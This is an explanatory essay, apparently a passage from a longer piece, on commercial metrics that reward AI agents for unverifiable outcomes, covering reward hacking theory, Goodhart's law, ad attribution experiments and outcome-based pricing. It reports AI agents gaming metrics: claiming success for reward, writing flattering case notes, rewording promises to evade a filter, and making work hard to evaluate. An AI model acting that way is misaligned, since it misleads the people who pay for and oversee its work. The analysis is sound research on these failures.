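# Commercial metrics that reward AI agents for outcomes humans cannot verify

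## What makes an outcome hard to verify, and how its metric is gamed

Companies use software agents to bid for advertising space, rank videos, answer customers and sell products, and judge them by numbers such as revenue, clicks, ratings and closed cases. Each number stands in for something the company wants but cannot easily observe, so an agent can sometimes raise the number without achieving it. Economists have studied this problem for decades in salespeople, teachers and managers. AI safety researchers study it in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

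An agent here is any system that chooses actions and is trained, selected or paid according to a metric, such as an ad-bidding algorithm or a language model that negotiates by email. Economists also use the word for people, and the older results below are about people. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome someone wants. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve that outcome, or that harm it. An outcome is hard to verify when nobody can establish the truth about it by the time the reward is due, or when doing so would take more money or effort than it is worth.

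Suppose a software company rents an AI sales agent from a vendor. The agent writes to prospects, answers their questions and offers discounts, and the vendor charges 5 percent of the revenue the agent "generated". The March invoice includes a 12,000-dollar annual subscription that a chain of dental clinics bought after three messages from the agent. The order, the payment and the messages are not enough for a manager to verify that line. The manager would also need to know whether the clinics would have subscribed anyway, whether they will still be customers in two years, whether the software helps the front-desk staff, and whether the three messages in the vendor's log are the whole correspondence.

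According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), someone who hands over a task can check the result directly when they have the capability, tools and authority to evaluate it, and when the task leaves little room for opinion. Code with good test cases meets these conditions, unlike the clinics' subscription.

### Four reasons an outcome resists checking

Whether the agent generated the sale depends on what would have happened without it. No log can record that, however complete or accurate, because it never happened. Attributed revenue, which a bookkeeping rule credits to the agent, is therefore different from incremental revenue, which would not have come in without the agent.

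Some facts arrive late. The clinics may cancel next spring, or warn other clinics off. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the economist Bengt Holmström argued that pay should depend on delayed information if that information is valuable, and that letting executives cash in their stock options as quickly as they could in the 1990s was "clearly unsound". An executive's bonus can be delayed a few years, but a vendor that retrains its agent every night can't wait a year for the first renewal, so it trains on whatever the database holds that evening.

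To find out whether the software helps the receptionists in their work, the company can ask them or guess from how they behave. Holmström lists problems with asking: unhappy customers complain more often than happy ones report success, some respondents just had a bad day, and some of the most important customers have no time to reply. Even with an accurate satisfaction score, the company wouldn't know how much future business that satisfaction is worth.

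The vendor also holds the evidence. Holmström met this problem in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, where headquarters sent him to its factories to collect data for a model to guide investment. The people supplying the data wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. After some months he recommended dropping the project. A similar problem arises in software when a program computes an agent's reward from the agent's own log of its work. For such rewards, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, separates checking whether the log matches what the agent did from checking whether the evidence it relied on was sound. A program that checks live sources but relies on a false log still gives credit for work the agent never did.

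A company can remove the last obstacle by having someone else keep the log. It can wait for facts that arrive late, if waiting is practical, and ask better questions about private experience. But nobody can ever observe what would have happened to a single customer otherwise, so a company can at best estimate it across groups.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A policy, written $\pi$, is a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that the policy brings on average. A proxy is hackable, relative to the true reward and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

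$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

In words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. Give the sales agent two policies, with invented results in dollars per thousand messages:

| Policy | Credited to the agent (proxy) | Caused by the agent (true) |
|---|---|---|
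| Write to strangers | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Write to customers about to renew | 30,000 | 2,000 |

Switching from strangers to renewals adds 20,000 to the proxy and costs the company 6,000. The pair is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show that leaving something out of a proxy does not always make it hackable. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the attic alone scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom equally is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it while being worse for the owner. But small changes in what the owner wants can make a safe proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards every room equally is safe. If the kitchen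 is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen.

These lucky cases depend on the robot having only a few options. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions by small amounts in any direction, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, with each reward weighted by how often the policy leads to that situation and action. We can therefore picture the policies as points in a solid region, and each reward function as a uniform slope across it. If two slopes point in different directions, some step always goes up one and down the other. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not help,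 because those policies also fill a solid region.

The second theorem is that for any finite list of policies, there is some proxy that is informative, different from the true reward and unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem needs one more condition, which rules out a degenerate case where all the policies lie along a single line, but otherwise holds. A company that picks among five fixed sales scripts is therefore safer than one that trains a model freely. But it still has to find the safe proxy, and the proof constructs one from the true reward, which the company can't observe.

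Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is strict. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no training run will find that policy. Hackable rewards also are not always hacked in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

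*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed a less demanding definition. A reasonable proxy is one that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour (the "base policy"), and hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly the way people do. When a controller is trained to maximize average speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes get worse. The paper reports the same pattern in simulated pandemic policy, in blood glucose control and in language models trained on human ratings. The definition allows the proxy to diverge from the true reward in situations that ordinary behaviour never reaches, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out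 that an agent under heavy optimization might exploit those situations.

This fits commercial metrics better. Credited revenue probably tracked caused revenue while human salespeople decided whom to call, and that is why companies adopted it. A manager can also understand a comparison between the agent and whatever came before it, but making that comparison still requires some measurement of the true outcome.

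### Goodhart's law, noise and gaming

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

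*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that are all called Goodhart's law. The mildest is random error in the metric. When a score equals the true value plus random error, selecting the highest scores partly selects for luck, so the winners will be worse than their scores suggest. This affects every imperfect metric, but it is fairly harmless because the winners are still better than average.

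A metric is noisy if it contains errors the agent cannot influence, and gameable if the agent can widen the gap between the metric and the outcome it stands for. Collecting more data reduces only the noise. Averaging a salesperson's figures over twelve months instead of one cancels out most of the luck, but averaging the renewal-chasing agent's figures over twelve months gives the company a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Holmström's lecture has a model with no noise, in which the metric is the sum of real work and manipulation. The employer values only the work, but the more strongly it ties pay to the total, the more manipulation it gets. An article in Education Next gives a classroom example, in which schools spend three weeks each spring on test preparation that raises scores but builds few lasting skills.

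How much harm noise does depends on how often the metric is wildly wrong, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens to the true value as the score threshold for selection rises. When the true value and the error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the true value has twice the variance of the error, the expected true value of the selected cases approaches two thirds of the threshold. In this situation, which they call benign, the correlation between metric and goal fades to zero among the selected cases, but the goal keeps rising.

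When errors are occasionally enormous, an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extreme achievement. In one such example, Majka and El-Mhamdi also pair large errors with small true values, and the expected true value falls towards zero as the threshold rises. This pairing closely resembles gaming, where the overstatement is largest when the real contribution is smallest. However, their model only selects among outcomes and contains no agent working to produce errors, so the benign result is best read as the optimistic case for a trained agent.

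### Why effort moves to the measured task

Even an exact metric can do damage if it covers only part of the job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains why, and its result is economics' main contribution to this problem.

Suppose a human salesperson has two tasks: closing orders, which the company counts perfectly, and giving buyers honest advice about whether the product suits them, which the company cannot observe. For a fixed wage, the salesperson willingly works eight hours a day and divides them between the tasks as the company asks. The day's work is worth $100 × √(selling hours × advice hours), so either task is worthless without the other. Four hours of each yields $400.

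If the company then adds a commission on orders, the salesperson stops giving advice, because an hour of advice is as tiring as an hour of selling and earns no commission. The salesperson also works two extra hours and spends all ten hours selling. Measured effort rises from four hours to ten, but the day's value to the company falls from 400 dollars to zero.

Holmström and Milgrom proved a general version. If the unmeasured task is essential and competes with the measured one for the worker's attention, then among contracts that pay a flat sum plus a share of measured output, the best one sets the share to zero, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. They used this result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, because speed is easier to measure than courtesy and attention to detail. In less extreme cases, they advise employers to encourage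 the unmeasured task by lowering the commission on the competing task rather than abolishing it.

The effect of a commission on orders depends on whether closing orders and giving honest advice compete. If honest advice makes orders easier to close, the commission encourages advice as well, and under Holmström and Milgrom's formula the incentive should then be stronger. People who disagree about whether a sales metric is harmful are therefore often disagreeing about whether honest advice increases sales in that market.

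Some evidence comes from Anderson and Schmittlein's studies of electronics companies, which Holmström and Milgrom cite. These companies could either employ salespeople or use independent representatives on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure what each person sold. That fits the theory if we assume salespeople also build goodwill that nobody can measure, but it is a correlation and could have other explanations.

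Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this also applies to algorithms, even though they don't get tired or dislike risk. Their model replaces human effort with a finite budget of computation. Each dimension of quality has a true weight, and the agent acts on a mixture of the true weights and the weights in its evaluation. If the evaluation leaves out a dimension, only its true weight contributes to the mixture. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the evaluation covers one of them, and the evaluation's weights make up 80 percent of the mixture. The effective weights are then 1 for the measured dimension and 0.2 for the other. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts about 96 percent of its effort into the measured dimension and achieves about a sixth less value than it would with an even split, which is the best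 allocation.

In Wang and Huang's theorem, some distortion remains as long as evaluation influences the agent at all and omits something that matters. The size of the distortion depends on quantities the theorem doesn't specify, and it shrinks when work on the measured dimension also improves the unmeasured one. This result is weaker than their description of reward hacking as a structural equilibrium that no alignment method removes.

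### Loopholes, adaptation and misreporting

People use the word "gaming" for three things that have different culprits and different cures.

An optimizer can find a loophole in its reward. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of finishing the course, because the designers rewarded points and circling earned them. The sales agent that drifts towards customers about to renew is also exploiting a loophole, as human salespeople do. Holmström describes how salespeople with a monthly target push orders into the next month once they have hit the target or have no hope of hitting it. A flat commission on every sale removes the reason to delay orders. Loopholes can typically be closed like this, because the party that wrote the reward can rewrite it.

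Outside parties can adapt to the metric. When a platform ranks articles by clicks, publishers write headlines that attract clicks, and the ranking gets worse even if the algorithm has not changed. Borrowers can adapt to credit scores in the same way. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023) models scoring systems that people can manipulate and finds that statisticians who ignore manipulation costs tune their models in a way that is worse for society. Freezing the agent does not prevent this adaptation, because outside parties keep changing their behaviour after it is trained.

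A firm, or a branch of one, can misreport its own numbers. At the American bank Wells Fargo, headquarters measured branch managers daily on how many products they sold to existing customers, and some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. Holmström reports that the accounts brought the bank about 2.6 million dollars and cost it 185 million in penalties, besides damaging its reputation. In Atlanta, investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests in 44 of 56 schools and found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting pupils' answers. Misreporting falsifies the record of an outcome without changing the outcome itself. A better-designed reward does little to stop this, which takes someone with access to the original records and usually the law.

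Skalse and colleagues' definition describes loopholes most directly, because it holds the environment and the two reward functions fixed and varies only the policy. But loopholes can overlap with false records. If an agent that writes its own case notes learns to write flattering ones, that is a loophole in training and a false record in the accounts. Who is responsible then depends on what the company knew, which can't be determined from the metric.

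### When a check scales

Almost any careful check is enough when a company distrusts a metric that covers a few hundred decisions, but automated agents make millions of decisions. A check scales if the effort it takes grows more slowly than the number of decisions and it still works when agents are optimized against it.

Having people review every sales conversation takes too much time. At five minutes each, reviewing a thousand conversations a day takes 83 hours, and reviewing a million takes 83,000 hours, the full working day of more than 10,000 people. Reviewing a random sample of 400 takes the same time whether the agent holds a thousand conversations or a million, and it estimates the share of bad ones to within about five percentage points. A filter that flags the word "guaranteed" takes even less time, but it is easy to game, because an agent that loses reward whenever the filter fires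 will learn to make the same promise in other words.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) measures the cost of verification in experiments with 2,700 evaluated tasks per run. An agent rewarded for claiming success collected the reward without improving the true outcome. Verifying every task raised the rate of real success from 54 to 63 percent, but the return on investment fell, partly because the principal had to pay for all the checks. The best results came from combining verification with better decisions about which tasks to assign to the more capable and expensive agents.

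Evaluation work can also grow with the number of tools an agent has. Wang and Huang count the pairs of tools that could interact, which number 45 for ten tools and 190 for twenty. If a fixed share of those pairs needs its own test, doubling the tools roughly quadruples the evaluation work, and a budget that grows more slowly covers a shrinking fraction of what can go wrong. This conclusion depends on an assumption about how often tools interact in ways that matter, which Wang and Huang argue for but do not measure.

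A check's resistance to gaming is harder to establish, because a check can look excellent until someone trains an agent against it. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent gains more from making its work hard to evaluate than from doing it better. They offer only a partial argument that such a threshold exists. If it does, a company has to retest the check against every new agent, however well it worked against the last one.

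## Revenue credited to an agent and revenue it caused

Advertising software already makes more decisions than anyone could review by hand. When someone opens an app or a web page, programs bid against each other for the chance to show that person an ad. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (Lewis and Wong, 2022) reports that Netflix faced more than ten billion auctions a day, with less than ten milliseconds for each bid. The advertiser cannot follow these auctions. It gets a report of spending and sales and moves its budget to wherever each dollar seems to bring in the most.

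### Attribution rules

The sales in that report are attributed sales, meaning sales that a rule has credited to ads the buyer saw or clicked before the purchase. The usual rule, last-click attribution, credits the whole sale to the last ad the buyer clicked, provided the click fell within a set period before the purchase, such as seven days. An ad's attributed revenue is the total of the sales credited to it, and its return on ad spend (ROAS) is that revenue divided by the ad's cost. A campaign that costs $1,000 and is credited with $5,000 of sales has a ROAS of 5.

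Advertising companies know that attributed revenue differs from incremental revenue, which would not have come in without the ads. Google's *Understand your Conversion Lift based on users measurement data* explains that standard reports use attribution rules to count conversions (purchases, sign-ups and the like), while a lift study compares all conversions, regardless of those rules, between a group that saw the ads and a group that did not.

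Some rules divide the credit among several ads, most simply by giving every ad on the buyer's path an equal share. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) argues that credit should be proportional to what each ad added, so that a campaign that causes three times as many extra sales gets three times the credit. It also points out that the common ways of dividing credit don't include a comparison with what a campaign added. They can therefore split credit among five ads for a sale that would have happened without any of them.

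Lewis and Wong use a very simple model to show where credited and caused sales part ways. A person who sees no ads buys with probability $\alpha$, each ad adds $\beta$ to that probability, and each ad costs $c$. For a person who sees $x$ ads,

$$\text{cost per sale} = \frac{xc}{\alpha + x\beta}, \qquad \text{cost per incremental sale} = \frac{c}{\beta}.$$

The advertiser makes money when the second figure is lower than its gross profit on a sale, and $\alpha$ does not affect this condition. But the first figure has $\alpha$ in its denominator, so an ad looks cheaper when its audience was more likely to buy without it.

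An ad can reach either of two groups of 100 people. Reaching either group costs $200, and each purchase is worth $100. In group A, 50 percent buy without the ad and 51 percent buy with it. In group B, the ad raises the share who buy from 2 percent to 6 percent. The attribution rule credits the ad with every purchase by someone it reached.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers without the ad | 50 | 2 |
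| Buyers with the ad | 51 | 6 |
| Attributed revenue | $5,100 | $600 |
| Caused revenue | $100 | $400 |
| ROAS on attributed revenue | 25.5 | 3 |
| ROAS on caused revenue | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cost per sale | $3.92 | $33.33 |
| Cost per incremental sale | $200 | $50 |

The ad loses $100 on group A and makes $200 on group B. A company that relies on the attributed figures will put its whole budget into A, and its reported results will improve even though it starts to lose money.

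### How a bidder finds group A

A bidding program can learn to look for people who were about to buy without being told to. Suppose it starts by showing ads fairly widely and logs whether a credited purchase followed for each person. It then trains a model on the log to predict purchases from what it knows about people, such as the pages they visited, their searches and when they last bought something. The best predictors are mostly signs that someone is already shopping for the product.

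The program bids in proportion to the prediction. If the advertiser pays $100 per credited sale and the model gives someone a 4 percent chance of buying, the program can bid up to $4. It therefore wins the auctions for likely buyers and loses the others. Many of the likely buyers do buy, the attribution rule credits the ads, and the new log entries confirm the model's predictions. The advertiser sees a high ROAS and raises the budget. The log looks the same whether an ad persuaded someone to buy or reached someone who was going to buy anyway, so more data of this kind will not correct the error.

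*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (Xu, Shao and colleagues, 2015) shows that a platform that bids on an advertiser's behalf can have a financial reason to leave things this way. In its example, one user has a 4 percent chance of buying after seeing the ad and a 3 percent chance otherwise. For another user, the chances are 2 percent and 0.1 percent. Rival bidders offer $3.50 for each user. A platform that bids on the chance of a purchase bids $4 and $2, wins the first user, and expects to collect $4 for an ad that cost it $3.50. If it bids on how much the ad raises that chance, it wins the second user instead. The advertiser can then expect 0.05 sales from the two users rather than 0.041, but the platform expects to collect only $2 for an ad that still cost it $3.50.

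Xu and colleagues then tried both strategies on Yahoo's bidding platform. They split users at random into three equal groups. One saw no ads from the test, one saw ads from a bidder that predicted purchases, and one saw ads from a bidder that predicted the increase. Five advertisers each gave the two bidders equal budgets for a week, and the researchers counted actions, such as purchases, over three weeks.

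| Advertiser | Actions with no ads | Extra actions, bidding on purchases | Extra actions, bidding on the increase | Actions credited to each bidder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 72 | 184 | 50 |
| 2 | 823 | 73 | 157 | 80 |
| 3 | 1,438 | 39 | 71 | 240 |
| 4 | 1,892 | 124 | 579 | 200 |
| 5 | 5,610 | 1,098 | 2,681 | 500 |

The bidder that bid on the increase produced between 82 and 367 percent more extra actions than the ordinary bidder. The differences for the third advertiser are small enough to be chance, but those for the fourth and fifth are much too large. Both bidders spent their whole budget at a fixed price per credited action, so an advertiser would have seen identical credited totals. The platform would have seen that the better bidder paid between 1 and 38 percent more for advertising space. The credited totals erred in both directions. They were six times too high for the third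 advertiser's ordinary bidder and less than half the true figure for the fifth's.

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose changing what the platform gets paid for. A platform that wants to maximize its income bids the probability of a purchase, times the price per credited sale, times the probability of getting the credit. If the advertiser makes the probability of credit proportional to the share of the purchase probability that the ad added, the purchase probability cancels out and the most profitable bid is proportional to the increase from the ad. That increase is hard to know because any one person either saw the ad or didn't.

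### eBay switches off its search ads

In 2012 eBay was bidding on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations, using algorithms it updated daily. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports what happened when the company turned parts of this system off.

The first test covered searches that contained eBay's name. Someone who types "ebay shoes" probably already intends to visit eBay, and an unpaid link to the site appears close below the paid one. In March 2012 eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines and kept buying them on Google for comparison. After allowing for trends on the other engines, clicks from Microsoft's engine to eBay fell by only 0.5 percent. The paper describes the remaining 99.5 percent as the share of lost paid clicks that came back through free search results, but it is actually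 the share of all clicks that eBay kept. A footnote puts the loss at about 1.5 percent of paid clicks. The estimate's margin of error is wide enough to include a loss of about 4 percent of all clicks. A later test in Germany, where eBay switched off ads on its name in 8 of the 16 states, found no measurable effect on revenue.

Searches such as "used gibson les paul" are a harder case, because the person may not know that eBay sells guitars. For 60 days, eBay stopped bidding on all such keywords in 68 of the 210 media regions of the United States. Those 68 regions accounted for about 30 percent of its US traffic. The researchers drew candidate regions at random and then used an algorithm to choose test and comparison regions whose sales had moved together.

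In the regions without ads, attributed sales, meaning anything a user bought within 24 hours of clicking an ad, fell by more than 72 percent. Total sales hardly changed, as the ads had added an estimated 0.66 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Clicks were also a poor measure of lost traffic. Most of the lost paid clicks were not replaced by unpaid ones, but one shopper may click through to eBay several times in a session. Measured in visits, most or all of the lost traffic returned through free search results or direct visits to eBay's site.

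A conventional analysis of eBay's data would have missed this. Before the test, a regression of revenue on ad spending implied that 10 percent more spending produced about 9 percent more revenue, a return on investment of over 4,100 percent. Controlling for region and date lowered the estimated return, but only to over 1,400 percent. Both estimates were misleading because eBay paid per click, so its spending rose whenever more people were looking for things to buy, which also raised revenue.

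The experiment produced an estimated return of −63 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −124 to −3. The ads brought in about $19 million a year, or 0.66 percent of US revenue of about $2.88 billion, and cost about $51 million. The revenue and cost figures come from public sources because eBay would not release its own, and the annual cost is one reported month multiplied by twelve. If that cost is modestly overestimated, the corrected interval would include breaking even, but the estimated return would still be far below 4,100 percent.

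The ads did bring in new registered users and raise purchases among people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. They had no measurable effect on more frequent buyers, who accounted for most of the attributed sales. eBay's metric therefore credited the ads with the most sales among the customers they influenced least, as in group A.

### Campaigns that did bring in customers

The eBay result is too narrow to show that online advertising does not work. Most Americans already knew about eBay, and Blake and colleagues warn that a new business without a known name might get a different result. The return they report is also short-term and leaves out what newly won customers might spend in later years.

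*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) covers a far wider range of firms. The researchers ran experiments inside 70,909 live campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, during one week in autumn 2021. Each campaign used Meta's standard purchase optimization, which works much like the loop described above. Meta collects data on who buys from the advertiser, predicts who else will buy, and shows those people the ads. The researchers set aside 5 percent of each campaign's audience and randomly withheld the ads from a tenth of that group. When the campaign won an auction for someone in that tenth, Meta showed the runner-up's ad instead.

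Most of these experiments were tiny. In the median one, only seven people who could see the ads made a purchase, so the study pooled the experiments to estimate the spread of true effects. The median campaign cost $38.16 per incremental customer, while a tenth of campaigns cost less than $5.86 and a tenth more than $241.95. Whether $38 is a good price depends on what a customer is worth to the firm, which the study did not measure.

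Smaller advertisers did much better, with a median of $12.37, against $74.06 for larger ones. Wernerfelt and colleagues do not establish why. Diminishing returns would explain the difference, and so would Blake and colleagues' account of eBay, in which ads work by telling people something they did not know.

For a further 5 percent of each audience, Meta showed the ads to likely clickers rather than likely buyers, and the median cost per incremental customer rose by 31 percent to $49.93. Predicted purchases were a better target than predicted clicks for most campaigns, even though neither measures the ad's effect. Clicks would have been the better target in about 10 percent of campaigns, and the researchers suspect that optimizing for purchases in those campaigns found people who were going to buy anyway. Two of the four authors worked at Meta during the research. Meta could review the paper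 for confidential information but could not block its publication over the findings.

### Field evidence from 2025 and 2026

TikTok buys ads to attract new users, and its own staff have measured how many users those ads bring in. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, compared the number of new users that TikTok's attribution system credited to paid ads with the results of 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets. In the eight comparisons they publish, attribution overstated the ads' effect by 179 to 334 percent, crediting them with 279 to 434 users for every 100 they actually brought in.

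TikTok could not run experiments continuously everywhere, so Li and colleagues used the ones it had to correct the daily figures. They trained a fairly simple statistical model to predict the experimental result from the calendar, the state of each campaign and signs of how fast TikTok was growing without ads. The model cut the error by 91 percent on later experiments that were not used to train it. Managers then used the corrected figures to move budgets, and the share of credited users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes at TikTok may account for some of the drop.

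The evidence on handing whole campaigns to software is more mixed. Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments, compared Meta's automated Advantage+ campaigns with manual ones in a review of 640 tests over 18 months, which relied on regions where advertisers withheld their ads (Marketecture, *Meta Advantage+ & Incrementality*). The manual campaigns did better 58 percent of the time, according to AdExchanger's *For Meta marketers, automation isn't always the advantage, but it's complicated*. Olivia Kory, Haus's chief strategy officer, told AdExchanger that the result was close and that people were wrong to read it as proof that automation fails. Such results can also go out of date quickly. In Haus's *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026), Meta's incremental attribution setting produced 1.26 times the incremental return of the standard setting,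 up from 0.80 times a year earlier.

Kory also said that click-based attribution understates Meta's effect by about 15 percent on average. *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (2025) describes one way an ad's effect can be undercounted, using the case of a major mobile game developer that shut off its ads. Paid installs had been pushing the developer's games up the app store rankings, where other people found and installed them for free. An attribution rule gives the ads no credit for those free installs. A randomized experiment can miss them too, because people in the group without ads see the same improved ranking.

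### Platforms that report their clicks late

Everything so far assumes that the attribution rule uses accurate records. But last-click attribution rewards the platform with the latest click, and that platform often reports the time of the click itself. Advertisers used to send clicks through a measurement company that recorded the time. *Beyond Last-Click* (An, Qi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the industry has largely stopped doing this, for privacy and speed. When the purchase happens in an app store or on a large marketplace, the platform's report is the advertiser's only source for the click time.

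Suppose a user clicks an ad on one platform at 10:40 and on another at 10:50, and buys at 11:00. The second platform should get the credit. If the first platform reports all its clicks 15 minutes late, its click appears to have happened at 10:55 and it gets the credit instead. With a delay of 25 minutes, its report would arrive after the purchase and it would get no credit. The platform doesn't know when the purchase will happen, so it picks the delay that gets it the credit most often.

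An and colleagues analysed this as a game. When two identical platforms each choose their best delay, the last-click rule can identify the true last click as little as 34 percent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. If the platforms differ in how long before a purchase their clicks tend to come, accuracy can fall almost to zero.

Their alternative, the Peer-Validated Mechanism, ignores the time a platform reports for its own clicks, except to check that the report came before the purchase. Platform $i$ gets credit when every other platform's click came earlier than a threshold $\alpha_i$. The advertiser sets the threshold so that

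$$\prod_{j \neq i} F_j(\alpha_i) = \beta_i,$$

where $F_j(\alpha_i)$ is the probability that platform $j$'s click comes before the threshold and $\beta_i$ is the probability, judged from past data, that platform $i$ has the last click. A platform can't increase its own credit by reporting late.

With two identical platforms, $\beta_i$ is one half and the threshold is the median click time, so each platform gets credit when the other's click came before the median. Half the time, one click falls on each side of the median, and only the platform with the later click gets credit. A quarter of the time, both clicks are early and both platforms get credit. In the remaining quarter, both are late and neither does. The mechanism therefore credits the true last click 75 percent of the time, and An and colleagues proved that no rule that makes honest reporting the best policy can do better for identical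 platforms. The advertiser pays once per sale on average, but sometimes pays twice and sometimes doesn't pay at all.

The gap between 34 and 75 percent is a worst case. In simulations based on real click times from four platforms, the new rule was about 4 percentage points more accurate with two identical platforms and about 30 points more accurate with five. A late report can still take credit away from a rival, which might matter to a platform competing for the same budget. An and colleagues leave that problem open. Their rule also aims only to find the last click, so even if it worked perfectly, it would still report $5,100 for group A and $600 for group B.

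### When one platform creates demand and another gets the credit

Suppose someone sees a kettle in a short video, decides to buy it, and orders it from a large online marketplace because returns are easier there. The video platform caused the sale, but the marketplace records it and may credit it to one of its own ads. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (Konitzer, 2026) models how this affects advertising budgets.

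A share $\tau$ of the buyers whom the video platform persuades do not trust its checkout and buy on the marketplace. The advertiser manages to trace a share $\phi$ of those purchases back to the video. The platform therefore gets credit for a fraction

$$\kappa = 1 - \tau(1 - \phi)$$

of the sales it caused, and its measured ROAS is its true ROAS times $\kappa$. If it persuades 1,000 people, 300 of them buy on the marketplace, and the advertiser can trace none of those, then $\kappa$ is 0.7.

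When some of a platform's sales go uncredited, its budget shrinks by more than the uncredited share. Konitzer assumes that the advertiser keeps spending until the measured return on the next dollar falls to some minimum, and that sales grow in proportion to spending raised to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A platform credited with a fraction $\kappa$ of its sales then receives $\kappa^{1/(1-\beta)}$ of the budget it would get if the advertiser could see its true effect. When sales grow with the square root of spending, the exponent is 2, so a platform that gets credit for 70 percent of its sales receives 49 percent of that budget. Splitting credit among several ads does not fix this, because the advertiser never connects the missing sales to the video.

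In an extreme version, more persuasive ads can reduce the platform's revenue if they mainly win over people who distrust its checkout, so that $\tau$ rises as the ads improve. In Konitzer's simulation, the platform's revenue peaks when its ads are about 1.7 times as effective as at the start. At 2.6 times, revenue is just over half the peak. The result depends on how steeply distrust rises with persuasiveness, which Konitzer assumes rather than measures.

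Another simulation compares ways of measuring the same campaign, which causes 15 extra purchases per 1,000 people. Last-touch attribution gives an estimate of 5.5. A marketing-mix model, which relates total sales to spending on each channel, gives 9.7 and wrongly credits some of the rest to the marketplace's ads, because spending on those ads rises whenever demand does. A randomized comparison gives 15.4, with a margin of error of 1. The errors would be this large if buyers behaved as Konitzer assumes, but the simulation doesn't measure how large they are in practice.

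PPC Land's *Meta's suite of truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact* reports Meta's estimate, from 307 studies, that attribution models which ignore incrementality credit other channels with 31 percent of the conversions Meta's ads cause. Meta sells these ads and gains if advertisers believe the estimate, but its direction fits Konitzer's model. Advertisers can overpay for a search ad that catches buyers at the last step for the same reason that they underpay for a video ad.

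Konitzer works at GrowthLoop, which sells the kind of randomized measurement he recommends. This method randomly assigns each customer on a list to see the ads or not, then compares everything the two groups buy. The advertiser therefore needs to know what each person bought on every channel, including the marketplace. Konitzer notes that a lift test run by the advertising platform usually doesn't meet this condition, because the platform has data on only some of the sales. Many advertisers won't meet it either if the marketplace doesn't tell them who their customers are.

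## Outcomes counted by the party that is paid for them

A platform that reports its own click times controls one entry in the advertiser's records, but companies that charge for AI agents by result define the result, keep the log of what the agent did, apply the definition to the log and send the bill.

This kind of pricing is spreading. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23 percent of companies building AI products charged by outcome, up from 18 percent six months earlier. In late August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had in recent months begun offering such terms to some major customers, for tasks such as handling support conversations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noted in *OpenAI新付费方式*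 (2026) that the story came from one person with direct knowledge and that OpenAI declined to comment. A week later, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said publicly that the company was experimenting with prices based on business outcomes (Hu, 2026, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*).

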